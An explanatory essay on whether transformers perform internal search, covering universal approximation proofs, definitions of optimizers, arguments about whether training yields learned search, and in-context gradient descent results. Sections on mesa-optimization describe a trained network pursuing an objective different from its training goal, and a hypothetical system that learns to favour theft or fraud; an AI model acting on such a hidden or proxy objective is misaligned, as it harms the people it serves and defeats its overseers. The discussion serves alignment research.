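# Whether transformers search or only compute: what universal approximation shows

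## The claim and the terms it uses

Nearly every large language model in use today, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a transformer, a kind of artificial neural network. People disagree about how to describe what a transformer does when it produces an answer. Some hold that it only computes, turning an input into an output much as a pocket calculator does, and that it is misleading to say it "searches" for an answer. They usually support this view with the mathematical result that transformers are universal function approximators. Roughly, this means that for any function in a certain broad class and any margin of error, some transformer approximates the function to within that margin.

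### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand entries long, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each consisting of attention and a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at a given position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Position *i* receives the sum over *j* of *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where the weight *a*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) and *d* is the length of the key vectors. In "The cat slept because it was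 tired", the position of "it" might put most of its weight on "cat", which moves information about the cat into the vector for "it". A set of explanatory notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), approaches attention from an older problem in statistics, that of guessing a function's value at a new input from a collection of its inputs and outputs. A natural guess is an average of the known outputs that gives more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new one, and attention is an average of this kind.

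The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The number of layers does not depend on how hard the input is, so a model with 80 layers applies all 80 to both "2 + 2 =" and a hard chess problem. Pickard's *AI Is Computation* therefore describes the forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth, which stops after a number of operations bounded by the layer count, the context window (the longest input the model accepts) and implementation details.

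After each forward pass, a small program around the network picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, defines a language model along these lines, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next token, with text produced by repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the sequence. The whole loop has no fixed depth, so a limit on one pass need not be a limit on the loop, though claims about the two are easy to confuse.

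### Functions and algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output, regardless of the process that produces the output. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and different algorithms can compute the same function.

The greatest common divisor function maps two whole numbers to the largest whole number that divides both, so it maps 48 and 18 to 6. One way to compute it is to try every number from 1 to 18, keep those that divide both (1, 2, 3 and 6), and return the largest. Euclid's algorithm uses repeated division instead, without listing candidates. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The two methods give the same output for every pair of numbers, although only the first is a search.

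### The argument in three steps

The claim that transformers do not search has no obvious originator. It is a recurring argument, and people often state only part of it. Written out in full it goes:

1. Transformers are universal function approximators.
2. A function approximator maps inputs to outputs, as a calculator does.
3. It is therefore misleading to say that a transformer searches.

*The whole network as one function*, from an online course by Clawdemy, states the middle step almost word for word: "the network evaluates a function the way a calculator does". The course is meant to dispel the idea that a model understands anything or has thoughts about the user's question, and it does not discuss search. But anyone who accepts this reasoning about understanding could apply it to search with little change.

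Clawdemy points out that a model with fixed settings, like a calculator, returns the same answer to the same input. This seems to conflict with an objection from Andy Baio, which Willison (2023) relays in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, that calculators are repeatable while language models give a slightly different reply each time. Both can be true because the forward pass is separate from the loop around it. The forward pass produces the same probabilities for a given input (apart from small numerical differences between runs on real hardware), and the replies vary because the loop then draws a token at random. A calculator is therefore a decent model of one forward pass but a poorer model of a chatbot.

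The comparison is also weak because a calculator arrives at its answer in a radically different way from a language model, as Boykis stresses in a 2024 issue of the newsletter Normcore Tech. Both pair inputs with outputs, and in some cases they compute the same function, but they use different algorithms.

Describing a transformer as a function does not rule out that it searches. A calculator with a key for the greatest common divisor could use Euclid's method or try every number in turn, and "it maps inputs to outputs" would be true either way. To conclude that a transformer does not search, one needs some fact about its procedure, which might come from the limits of a fixed number of layers or from experiments on what particular networks do inside.

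### Three meanings of "search"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "search", which people use for at least three different things.

In everyday use, "search" means retrieving stored material, as a web search engine does. Willison had this meaning in mind when he proposed "calculator for words". He was warning people against using ChatGPT as a replacement for Google, because a model is too small to retain every fact from its training text. One model of the time, LLaMA 7B, fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file. In this sense, "a calculator, not a search engine" is sound practical advice, but it has no bearing on whether a network compares options. Willison also described an exception for systems such as Microsoft's Bing in 2023. In these systems, the language model identifies when a web search might help, a search engine outside the network runs it, and the results go into the prompt.

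Retrieval can also happen inside a transformer. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, explains attention by saying that the model searches its entire context for the data needed at the current step. Matching queries to keys does resemble a lookup, and it involves comparing many items. But the items are pieces of the text so far, and the scores measure how relevant each is to the current position. The mechanism alone doesn't require the items to be possible answers, or the scores to measure how good an answer would be. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* lists "just" searching in a look-up table, along with "just" pattern matching, among the dismissive phrases people use about language models, and complains that different people mean different things by them. Sceptics may therefore dismiss a model either by saying that it merely searches or by saying that it doesn't search at all.

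The argument has to rule out candidate search, which means generating or representing several options, evaluating them, and choosing by the result. A conventional chess program does this explicitly when it generates legal moves, works out positions they could lead to, scores those positions and plays the move with the best prospects. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure of the same kind. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* emphasises that engineers programmed this procedure into AlphaZero and that no network discovered it during training. It is harder to settle whether a network with no such program attached could do something similar within its own layers. From here on, "search" alone means candidate search, though researchers dispute exactly what counts as candidate search.

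Before training, the weights are random. The training program measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. This process is naturally described as a search through possible settings of the weights. The search ends when training ends, and the weights stay fixed when someone later types a question into the finished model. We can't infer directly from the fact that training was a search what kind of procedure it found.

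Optimisation might occur both when a transformer is trained and when it runs, so it is easy to confuse the two stages. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* considers a transformer that receives examples of a nonlinear relationship in its input and has to predict further values. People normally solve such problems by adjusting parameters over many rounds, but the transformer's weights do not change as it makes its predictions. One explanation is that training has produced a network whose forward pass carries out its own optimisation procedure on the numbers passing through its layers. This explanation may or may not be right in a given case, but fixed weights do not rule it out.

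### One premise, opposite conclusions

If universal approximation settled what goes on inside a network, one would expect people who cite it to agree. They do not.

In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, Zack M. Davis (2024) uses the idea to argue against a particular theory of danger, in which training a network produces an intelligent agent inside it with goals of its own. He replaces "deep neural networks" throughout with a deliberately dull name, "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators", because he thinks words like "training" bring to mind a wild animal that may turn on its owner. Davis observes that fitting a straight line to some points by minimising squared error does not make the line contain a representation of error-minimising, and he sees no reason to expect otherwise of a bigger curve-fitting exercise.

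But he doesn't go nearly as far as the three-step argument. He concedes that functions are so general that he can't rule out a function approximator implementing an agent. His default guess is that somebody will build an agent on purpose and use function approximators as parts of it. His example is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in which one approximator supplies probabilities for moves, another estimates who will win, and both guide a separate search program.

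A commenter on the essay's page objects that the term "function approximator" glosses over an important question: "how is the function computed?" Some internal process must turn the input into the output, and the commenter suggests the name "approximative function calculators" to keep this in view. The commenter also guesses, without offering evidence, that a network that plays games well might look ahead internally, since it helps a player to think "if I do this, my opponent could do that, and then I could do the other". In that case, the search over weights during training would have found a network that itself searches. Though this is only a guess, the reply shows that one can accept everything Davis says about function approximation and leave internal search open. Another commenter rightly argues that calling something a function approximator has force only with a further argument that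 function approximators cannot, or are unlikely to, show the behaviour in dispute.

*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* argues from universality in the opposite direction to the sceptics. It says a recurrent network (an older design that feeds its own state back into itself) could emulate Monte Carlo tree search, because networks are universal approximators and recurrent ones can in principle run any algorithm. The author immediately qualifies this, and the qualification is needed because training may not find such a network even if one could exist.

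People have also used the theorem to raise expectations of AI. Rational Animations' *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025) is a video about the risk of human extinction, made with the campaign group ControlAI. Its narrator says that AI training draws on "fundamental principles of computation" which suggest that a sufficiently large model should be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. A commenter on the script's page, *RA x ControlAI video: What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, objects that polynomials and sine waves have the same property, yet nobody expects a sufficiently long polynomial to write novels. The commenter adds that how well a learning method generalises, meaning how it does on inputs it did not meet in training, matters far more for general ability, and that the theorem is not relevant to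 this. The commenter first called the use of the theorem dishonest, then withdrew the word. Someone from the production team later agreed that the criticism seemed broadly correct, but reported that the script's main author did not accept it.

The objection to the video also applies to the three-step argument. The theorem is about which functions from inputs to outputs some network could approximate. That isn't enough to show that AI will match people or that a trained transformer never weighs one option against another.

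### Why the distinction matters

Whether a network searches matters in practice because it may affect how the network handles new situations. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* quotes a question from earlier research on chess: can networks learn to use algorithms such as look-ahead internally, or are they better thought of as large collections of heuristics and memorised data? A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the input to an output without comparing options. The hope is that an answer would help people anticipate what future networks can do. Two drivers may look the same on familiar roads, but if a road closes, the one who memorised a list of turns is stuck, while the one who can compare routes on a map may still arrive.

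The same flexibility can be unwelcome. Davis imagines a system that searches for real-world actions that increase the money in a bank account. If it found through search that theft or fraud raised the balance, it would learn to favor them, even if its builders had never thought of either.

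## What counts as searching, and whether training would produce it

Candidate search closely resembles a definition of an optimizer that much of the later debate starts from. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective, and explicitly represents that objective. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether the system is an optimizer.

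The program that trains a neural network is an optimizer in this sense. The network it produces might be one too, for instance if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its objective might differ from the one used in training. A network trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red might end up looking for red things instead, and nobody would notice until it was tested with doors of another color.

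### Rival definitions

Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can construct any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try several routes and keep the best, so it uses its sensors to correct its course in flight. Demski's other examples of control include thermostats and, in a more complex form, plants. A chess program is both, because it chooses each move by examining many alternatives, but every move it plays in a real game counts. Demski notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection, and doubts that this is obviously the right choice, since control processes can also be powerful.

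In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) uses "search" for what Demski calls selection. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. He defines it by what it can do because people seldom plan by listing complete plans. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first finds a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. This rules out most possible trips without considering each one. Wentworth counts such planning as search, but Vendrov thinks human problem-solvers may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, which makes their reasoning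 "not very search-like".

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimiser by when they do the work of finding a good answer. Suppose *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how bad answer *y* is for problem *x*. A direct optimiser takes a new *x* and looks for a *y* that makes *L*(*x*, *y*) small. An amortised optimiser starts from a collection of problems *x*ᵢ with good answers *y*ᵢ, learns a function *f* that brings each *f*(*x*ᵢ) close to *y*ᵢ, and answers a new problem with *f*(*x*). Learning *f* takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, while an amortised player would have to be trained on millions of games. AlphaGo combines the two by using neural networks with a separate search program.

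Seen from outside, a trained transformer is an amortised optimiser, but Millidge points out that for some problems the best function *f* might itself contain a direct optimiser. He suspects that a powerful direct optimiser would be hard to fit into a fixed number of layers, though he says he is unsure.

### Six cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to familiar procedures. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them until each unknown stands alone. A* (pronounced "A star") finds a shortest route by repeatedly extending the partial route with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Gradient descent is the method of repeated small adjustments used to train most neural networks. Some verdicts below come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the rest are inferred from the definitions'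 wording.

| Procedure | Searches internally, with an explicit objective | Evaluates many candidates | General-purpose search | Direct or amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No | Amortised, in an extreme form |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Neither fits well |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | No | Disputed | Direct |
| A* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes, if it takes many steps | Yes | Direct |
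| Chess engine that examines positions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it accepts other scoring rules | Direct, often with an amortised part |

Gauss-Jordan elimination is the hardest case for Wentworth's definition of search. Vendrov objects that the definition includes it, which he finds strange because the method goes straight to the solution without evaluating any possibilities. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's essay, has the same complaint about inverting a matrix to fit a line to data. One reply under Vendrov's essay is that general-purpose search excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, but it is unclear whether "all solvable sets of linear equations" counts as a small number.

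Euclid's algorithm and Gauss-Jordan elimination compute an answer without looking up a stored one or comparing options, and a transformer might work this way on some tasks. A thermostat does not search, even though its owner can change its goal, so a changeable goal is not enough to make something a search.

### Would training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce search because some tasks need a very complicated policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), and search is a compact way to express one. A program that solves mazes in general can be much shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training is biased towards short descriptions, it might arrive at the general program even when the training data contain only one maze. The same would apply to chess and Go, where one strategy of looking ahead works across an enormous number of positions.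 Search would not help a network that has to memorise random labels, because they have no pattern to compress.

Varied training problems might push in the same direction. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of options. Suppose training supplies *P* bits in all. Building a network that can do *x* bits of its own optimisation on each problem uses up *f*(*x*) of them, and training spreads the rest over *N* kinds of problem that each need different behaviour. Each problem then benefits from

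(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits. If each internal bit costs 20 to build, so that *f*(*x*) = 20*x*, the total is *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − 20/*N*), and internal search pays off only when there are more than 20 kinds of problem. (The figure of 20 is purely an illustration.) Hubinger and colleagues themselves call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

They also give reasons why search might not appear. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. Training also improves a network by small changes, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Many models of the time needed far more computation in training than in use, and for these they thought a network of finely tuned heuristics was the more favourable outcome.

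Vendrov replies that the compactness argument suits human programmers better than gradient descent. Programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive. The extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably about as short as a sorting program can be, but it is hopelessly slow. Training a network, by contrast, fixes the amount of computation in advance. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory, and asks which settings give the best approximate answer within it. Any computation used to compare options is unavailable for improving a direct answer, and he sees little pressure towards short descriptions to make up for this.

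He allows for exceptions. Randomised mazes have few regularities to exploit, so heuristics have little advantage there and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. Evolution also favours short descriptions, because a genome has to specify a brain indirectly and in limited space, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. His argument concerns only search, and a network might still learn control.

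Wentworth answers that people who expect search to be too slow are picturing a method that generates complete plans and rejects the ones that fail. Better methods use heuristics, and one general way to produce a heuristic is to drop some of the problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length is a useful estimate for guiding A* through the real maze. The same estimate works for any start and finish, so the heuristic depends much more on the surroundings than on the goal. A search procedure can also call itself with a different goal. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan the drive to Sacramento. A single procedure that accepts many goals would therefore save a lot of space.

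This moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks, and he added Wentworth's points to his list of caveats. But he observed that the argument from self-calling search applies only to recurrent networks, and transformers aren't recurrent. *Searching for Search* explains that a transformer layer can't pass information back to itself, so if a routine has to run at five points in one forward pass, training must learn it separately in five places. A procedure that takes ten lines of ordinary code could therefore need a long description in a transformer. This considerably weakens the compactness argument for a single pass, but weakens it less for the loop that generates text, because that loop runs the same layers again for every token.

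Vendrov also continued to reject the premise that training favours compactness. Wentworth accepts it because a policy that needs few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to land on one. Vendrov thinks training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. If large networks had short descriptions, he argued, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in 2022 he saw networks shrink by only about half before they got much worse. Lucius Bushnaq replied that training would already strongly favour a network with half its directions free to vary, and that free directions need not line up with individual weights that one could delete. He also offered some mathematics hinting that small weights and short descriptions go together, but the two did not settle the question.

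*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a middle position, comparing a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics that developed through years of slower calculation and may include fragments of look-ahead. On this view, we should expect transformers to use a messy mixture of heuristics and look-ahead, with little that resembles a textbook algorithm. The essay makes some testable predictions, including that small networks will learn heuristics for the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit) instead of the standard exact methods. A commenter expects a network to learn an exact method if it has more layers than the weight limit has units, because each layer could then carry out one stage.

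### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Researchers have been able to examine one proposed optimiser inside transformers weight by weight. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the forward pass itself performs gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. This would account for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from those examples.

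In their basic task, the network receives *N* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ = *Wx*ᵢ for some hidden matrix *W* that differs from task to task. It must predict the output for a new input *x*. An ordinary learning program could start with *W* = 0 and take one gradient step to reduce the average squared error. With step size *η*, this gives *W* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ, and so the prediction

(*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*).

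This is the attention formula without the exponential, with *x* as the query, the *x*ᵢ as keys and the *y*ᵢ as values. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the products of the new input with the old ones are 3 and 6. The weighted sum of outputs is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, the correct output for the rule "double it". Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a single layer of this "linear" attention do exactly such a step.

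The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. The researchers then trained a layer on a stream of new tasks, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each, and compared it with a well-tuned gradient step on 10,000 further tasks. The predictions agreed almost perfectly. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets worked equally well. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) offers a reason why training would produce these weights, which is that one linear attention layer can do no better than a gradient step.

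The evidence is less clear for deeper networks. Five-layer networks did better than five ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these networks behaved like a modified form of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, once its settings were tuned separately for each layer. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error. Agreement was also worse with standard attention, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

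*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) disputes extending this result to real language models. The networks above were trained specifically on in-context regression, whereas a language model's ability to learn in context emerges from training on ordinary text. The paper calls the claimed equivalence "too strong for real-world models" and cites sensitivity to the order of the examples as evidence against it. In the formula above, a gradient step on all the examples adds up their contributions, so their order has no effect.

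A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* finds the case for gradient descent stronger, citing 12-layer transformers that matched the results of a small network trained for 5,000 gradient steps. But 12 layers can hardly carry out 5,000 sequential steps, so matching the results doesn't show that the transformers use the same procedure.

Suppose a network does take a few steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, and Millidge mentions in-context regression as a possible direct optimiser within a pass. But Vendrov would not call five steps of gradient descent in a very large space search-like, since so little of the work consists of comparing options. The case for search is weaker still with a single layer, which never calculates the squared error of a candidate *W* and would need different weights to minimise some other error,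 so it does not meet Wentworth's definition either. One can just as accurately describe its computation as a sum of known outputs, weighted by how well their inputs match the new one. The result is good evidence that fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure, but poor evidence that transformers search.

### Signs that experiments can look for

Taken together, the definitions suggest four things to look for inside a network.

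1. It represents several candidates, such as alternative moves or routes.
2. It represents an evaluation of each one.
3. Its choice depends on those evaluations, so that changing a candidate's score can change the output.
4. Its goal can change, and the same machinery then finds a solution for the new goal.

Candidate search needs only the first three. The last matters for general-purpose search, and a network could have it without listing candidates.

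Candidates and scores are better evidence of search if they appear partway through a forward pass and later layers use them. The token probabilities at the end of the pass are weaker evidence because, although they may look like scores for thousands of candidates, a collection of heuristics could produce them.

Researchers often look for them with a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Searching for Search* warns that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target. For example, a probe meant to detect whether the king is safe in a chess position might instead respond to the number of pieces on the board. A stronger test is activation patching, in which researchers replace internal activity in one run with activity from another and see how the output changes. The results can still be hard to interpret, because it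 is difficult to change what a network represents about the king without disturbing much else.

A negative result may also be wrong, because a probe trained to find individual moves could miss a search that compares threats or groups of similar positions instead.

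## What the universal approximation theorems prove

Universal approximation theorems concern only inputs and outputs, but mathematicians often prove them by building a network by hand, so we know exactly how it works. The standard constructions look much more like lookup tables than like calculators or search algorithms.

### The classical theorem

The oldest theorems concern a simpler network than a transformer. It takes a list of *d* numbers, *x*, and passes it through one hidden layer of *K* units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a threshold and applies a fixed nonlinear function *ρ*, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

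*g*(*x*) = Σ *v*ₖ *ρ*(*w*ₖ·*x* − *b*ₖ).

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function if *ρ* is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved that, for a continuous *ρ*, the theorem holds if and only if *ρ* is not a polynomial. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, an explanatory post, sets out their result. A polynomial such as *ρ*(*z*) = *z*² fails because every unit produces a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, however many units there are.

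The full theorem is that for every continuous function *f* on a compact set and every error *ε* > 0, some width *K* and choice of weights bring *g*(*x*) within *ε* of *f*(*x*) at every point *x* in the set. "Compact" here means bounded and including its own edges, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included.

The width *K* is chosen after *f* and *ε*, so it can depend on both. No fixed width works for all continuous functions, even if the designer may pick a new activation function for each one. Universality is therefore a property of the whole family of networks, not of any single network. A trained transformer has one set of weights and computes one function, so strictly speaking it is not a universal approximator.

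The restriction to continuous functions is less limiting than it seems, because continuous functions can approximate functions with jumps. Choosing the best of several options is a function with jumps, since a tiny change in the scores can change which option is best. A continuous function can match it everywhere except in a strip around each jump, and the strip can be arbitrarily narrow. Sutherland (2025) uses this in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation* to show that a jump in the correct answers need not prevent the error rate from coming arbitrarily close to zero.

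### A lookup table made of neurons

Sutherland also gives a construction for functions of one variable. Each unit outputs 1 if the input is at least the unit's threshold and 0 otherwise. If the function's slope never exceeds *M*, then *M*/*ε* units (rounded up) are enough for an error of *ε*.

For example, four units are enough to approximate *f*(*x*) = *x*² between 0 and 1, where the slope is at most 2, with an error of at most 0.5. Each unit's weight in the output is the increase in *x*² since the previous threshold.

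| Threshold | Output weight | Output from here to the next threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

For an input of 0.6, the first three units switch on, and the network outputs 0.25, while the true square is 0.36. The error is largest at 1, where the output is 0.4375 too low. Keeping the worst error below 0.1 takes 20 units, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 200.

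With several inputs, the intervals become cells. Sutherland sketches a network whose first two layers check whether the input lies in each cell, giving a 1 for the cell that contains it and a 0 for every other. The last layer holds a value for each cell and outputs the value for the cell marked 1. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. At a spacing of 0.1, there are 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰ for ten. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calculates that standard methods would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters to approximate a function of 1,000 inputs with an error of 0.1, if all we know is that the function has a bounded slope.

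*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Zach Furman, 2026) describes such constructions as "a continuous version of a lookup table". The description fits because the network identifies which cell the input is in and retrieves the value stored there.

A pocket calculator adds two eight-digit numbers by carrying out a procedure on the digits, because a table of the sums would need 10¹⁶ entries. Taking the proof as a guide to what transformers do inside would mean comparing them to a printed table of logarithms rather than a calculator.

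*Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* describes a network with two hidden layers of fixed width that can approximate every continuous function of *d* inputs, using a specially designed activation function. The activation function itself contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, one on each interval between consecutive whole numbers, so the weights only have to select the right intervals.

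Even a cleverer method would need exponentially many parameters to approximate arbitrary functions. Furman cites a theorem that Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 about all functions of *d* variables whose derivatives up to order *r* stay within a fixed bound. A method that describes every such function to within *ε* needs a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as *ε* to the power −*d*/*r*. For ten inputs, an error of 0.1 and *r* = 1, this is again 10¹⁰, up to a constant factor. With *r* = 5 it falls to 100, so smoother functions can require far fewer parameters.

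The theorem assumes that the parameters vary continuously with the target function, but networks need not meet this condition. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) describe how earlier researchers beat some classical lower bounds by encoding information in bits and using networks that grow deeper as the error shrinks. But even the faster rates they quote grow exponentially with the number of inputs for worst-case target functions.

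### The theorem for transformers

A transformer applies the same feed-forward network to every token, and its attention compares tokens only in pairs. It was therefore not obvious that transformers could approximate everything simpler networks can. In *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2019), Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that they can, for inputs of *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers.

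Their proof starts much as before, by dividing the input space into cubes of side *δ* and replacing the target with a function that is constant on each cube. A first group of feed-forward layers rounds every number in the input down to the grid, so all inputs in the same cube become identical.

The next step requires attention layers, because a feed-forward layer processes each token separately and the right output may depend on all of them. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the attention layers have to give "I" a different code in "I am happy" than in "I am Bob". A contextual mapping does this for every token in every sequence. Averaging the tokens would not be enough, since different sequences can have the same average.

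Yun and colleagues build the codes with attention layers. Each layer picks out tokens with one particular value and raises them by a multiple of the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in the sequence. Suppose the input is (0.25, 0.5), two tokens of one number each, on a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The layer for 0.25 raises the first token by four times the gap, to 1.25. The gap is now 0.75, so the layer for 0.5 raises the second token by four times that, to 3.5. A last layer adds 64 times the larger number to both tokens, which gives the codes 225.25 and 227.5.

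If the input is (0.25, 0.75) instead, the same layers give 434.25 and 438.75. The token 0.25 now has a different code because it has a different neighbour. Each code identifies the whole sequence except for its order, which position encodings supply.

A final group of feed-forward layers maps each code to the stored output for that token in that sequence. These steps use idealised parts, such as attention that puts all its weight on the highest score. Yun and colleagues then show that ordinary transformer layers can approximate the idealised ones closely enough.

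Every layer in this construction is tiny, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units. (A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side.) Only the number of layers grows, and it grows like *n*(1/*δ*)ᵈⁿ. For ten tokens (*n* = 10) of one number each (*d* = 1), at a spacing of *δ* = 0.1, the construction needs on the order of 10¹¹ layers. Large language models have around a hundred layers and represent each token by thousands of numbers. Yun and colleagues also argue that the number of parameters could not be much smaller in the worst case, because a function that is merely continuous may require a separate stored value for every cube.

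The count is lower for functions where reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way. Dividing by *n*!, the number of possible orders, reduces it from 10¹¹ to about 28,000. Transformers without position encodings can compute only functions of this kind.

The theorem assumes that the input length is fixed, that the inputs come from a compact set, and that the position encodings can take whatever values the proof needs. Yun and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers. They also let every position attend to every other, whereas in a language model each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so the theorem as stated does not apply to language models.

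The error is an average over the inputs:

(∫ ‖*f*(*X*) − *g*(*X*)‖ᵖ d*X*)^(1/*p*), for some finite *p* of at least 1.

A small average error still allows large errors on a small share of inputs, and the proof uses this. In the version without position encodings, the network outputs zero whenever two tokens round to the same values. Such inputs become rarer as the cubes shrink, so they hardly affect the average. This guarantee is weaker than that of the classical theorem, which bounds the error at every point.

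### A transformer that is not universal

The way a transformer represents position can prevent it from being a universal approximator. In *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) studied relative position encodings, which adjust each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. Google's T5 and many other language models use them.

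The proof needs only an input of *n* identical tokens. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors, and because the weights add up to one, the result is the same at every position, whatever the weights are. The feed-forward network then applies the same function at every position. However deep or wide the network is, every position ends up with the same vector, so the network can't come close to a function that outputs 1 at the first position and 0 at the rest.

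Luo and colleagues restored universality by multiplying each attention weight by a second learned number, so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. Their modified transformer solved two artificial tasks that depend on position, while the standard versions failed. However, the counterexample does not apply as it stands to a model whose input always starts with a distinctive marker, because the tokens are then never all identical.

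Although a model with relative encodings can lose universality, Luo and colleagues also point out that these encodings often work better in practice than the encodings in Yun's theorem, especially on sequences longer than those in training.

### Smaller constructions and compiled algorithms

Later researchers have looked for universal transformers with fewer parts. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, survey this work and report that a single attention layer with one head is enough if a feed-forward network follows it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, do without the feed-forward network by using two attention layers and linear transformations. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the two attention layers to one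 with a single head, and covers worst-case as well as average error.

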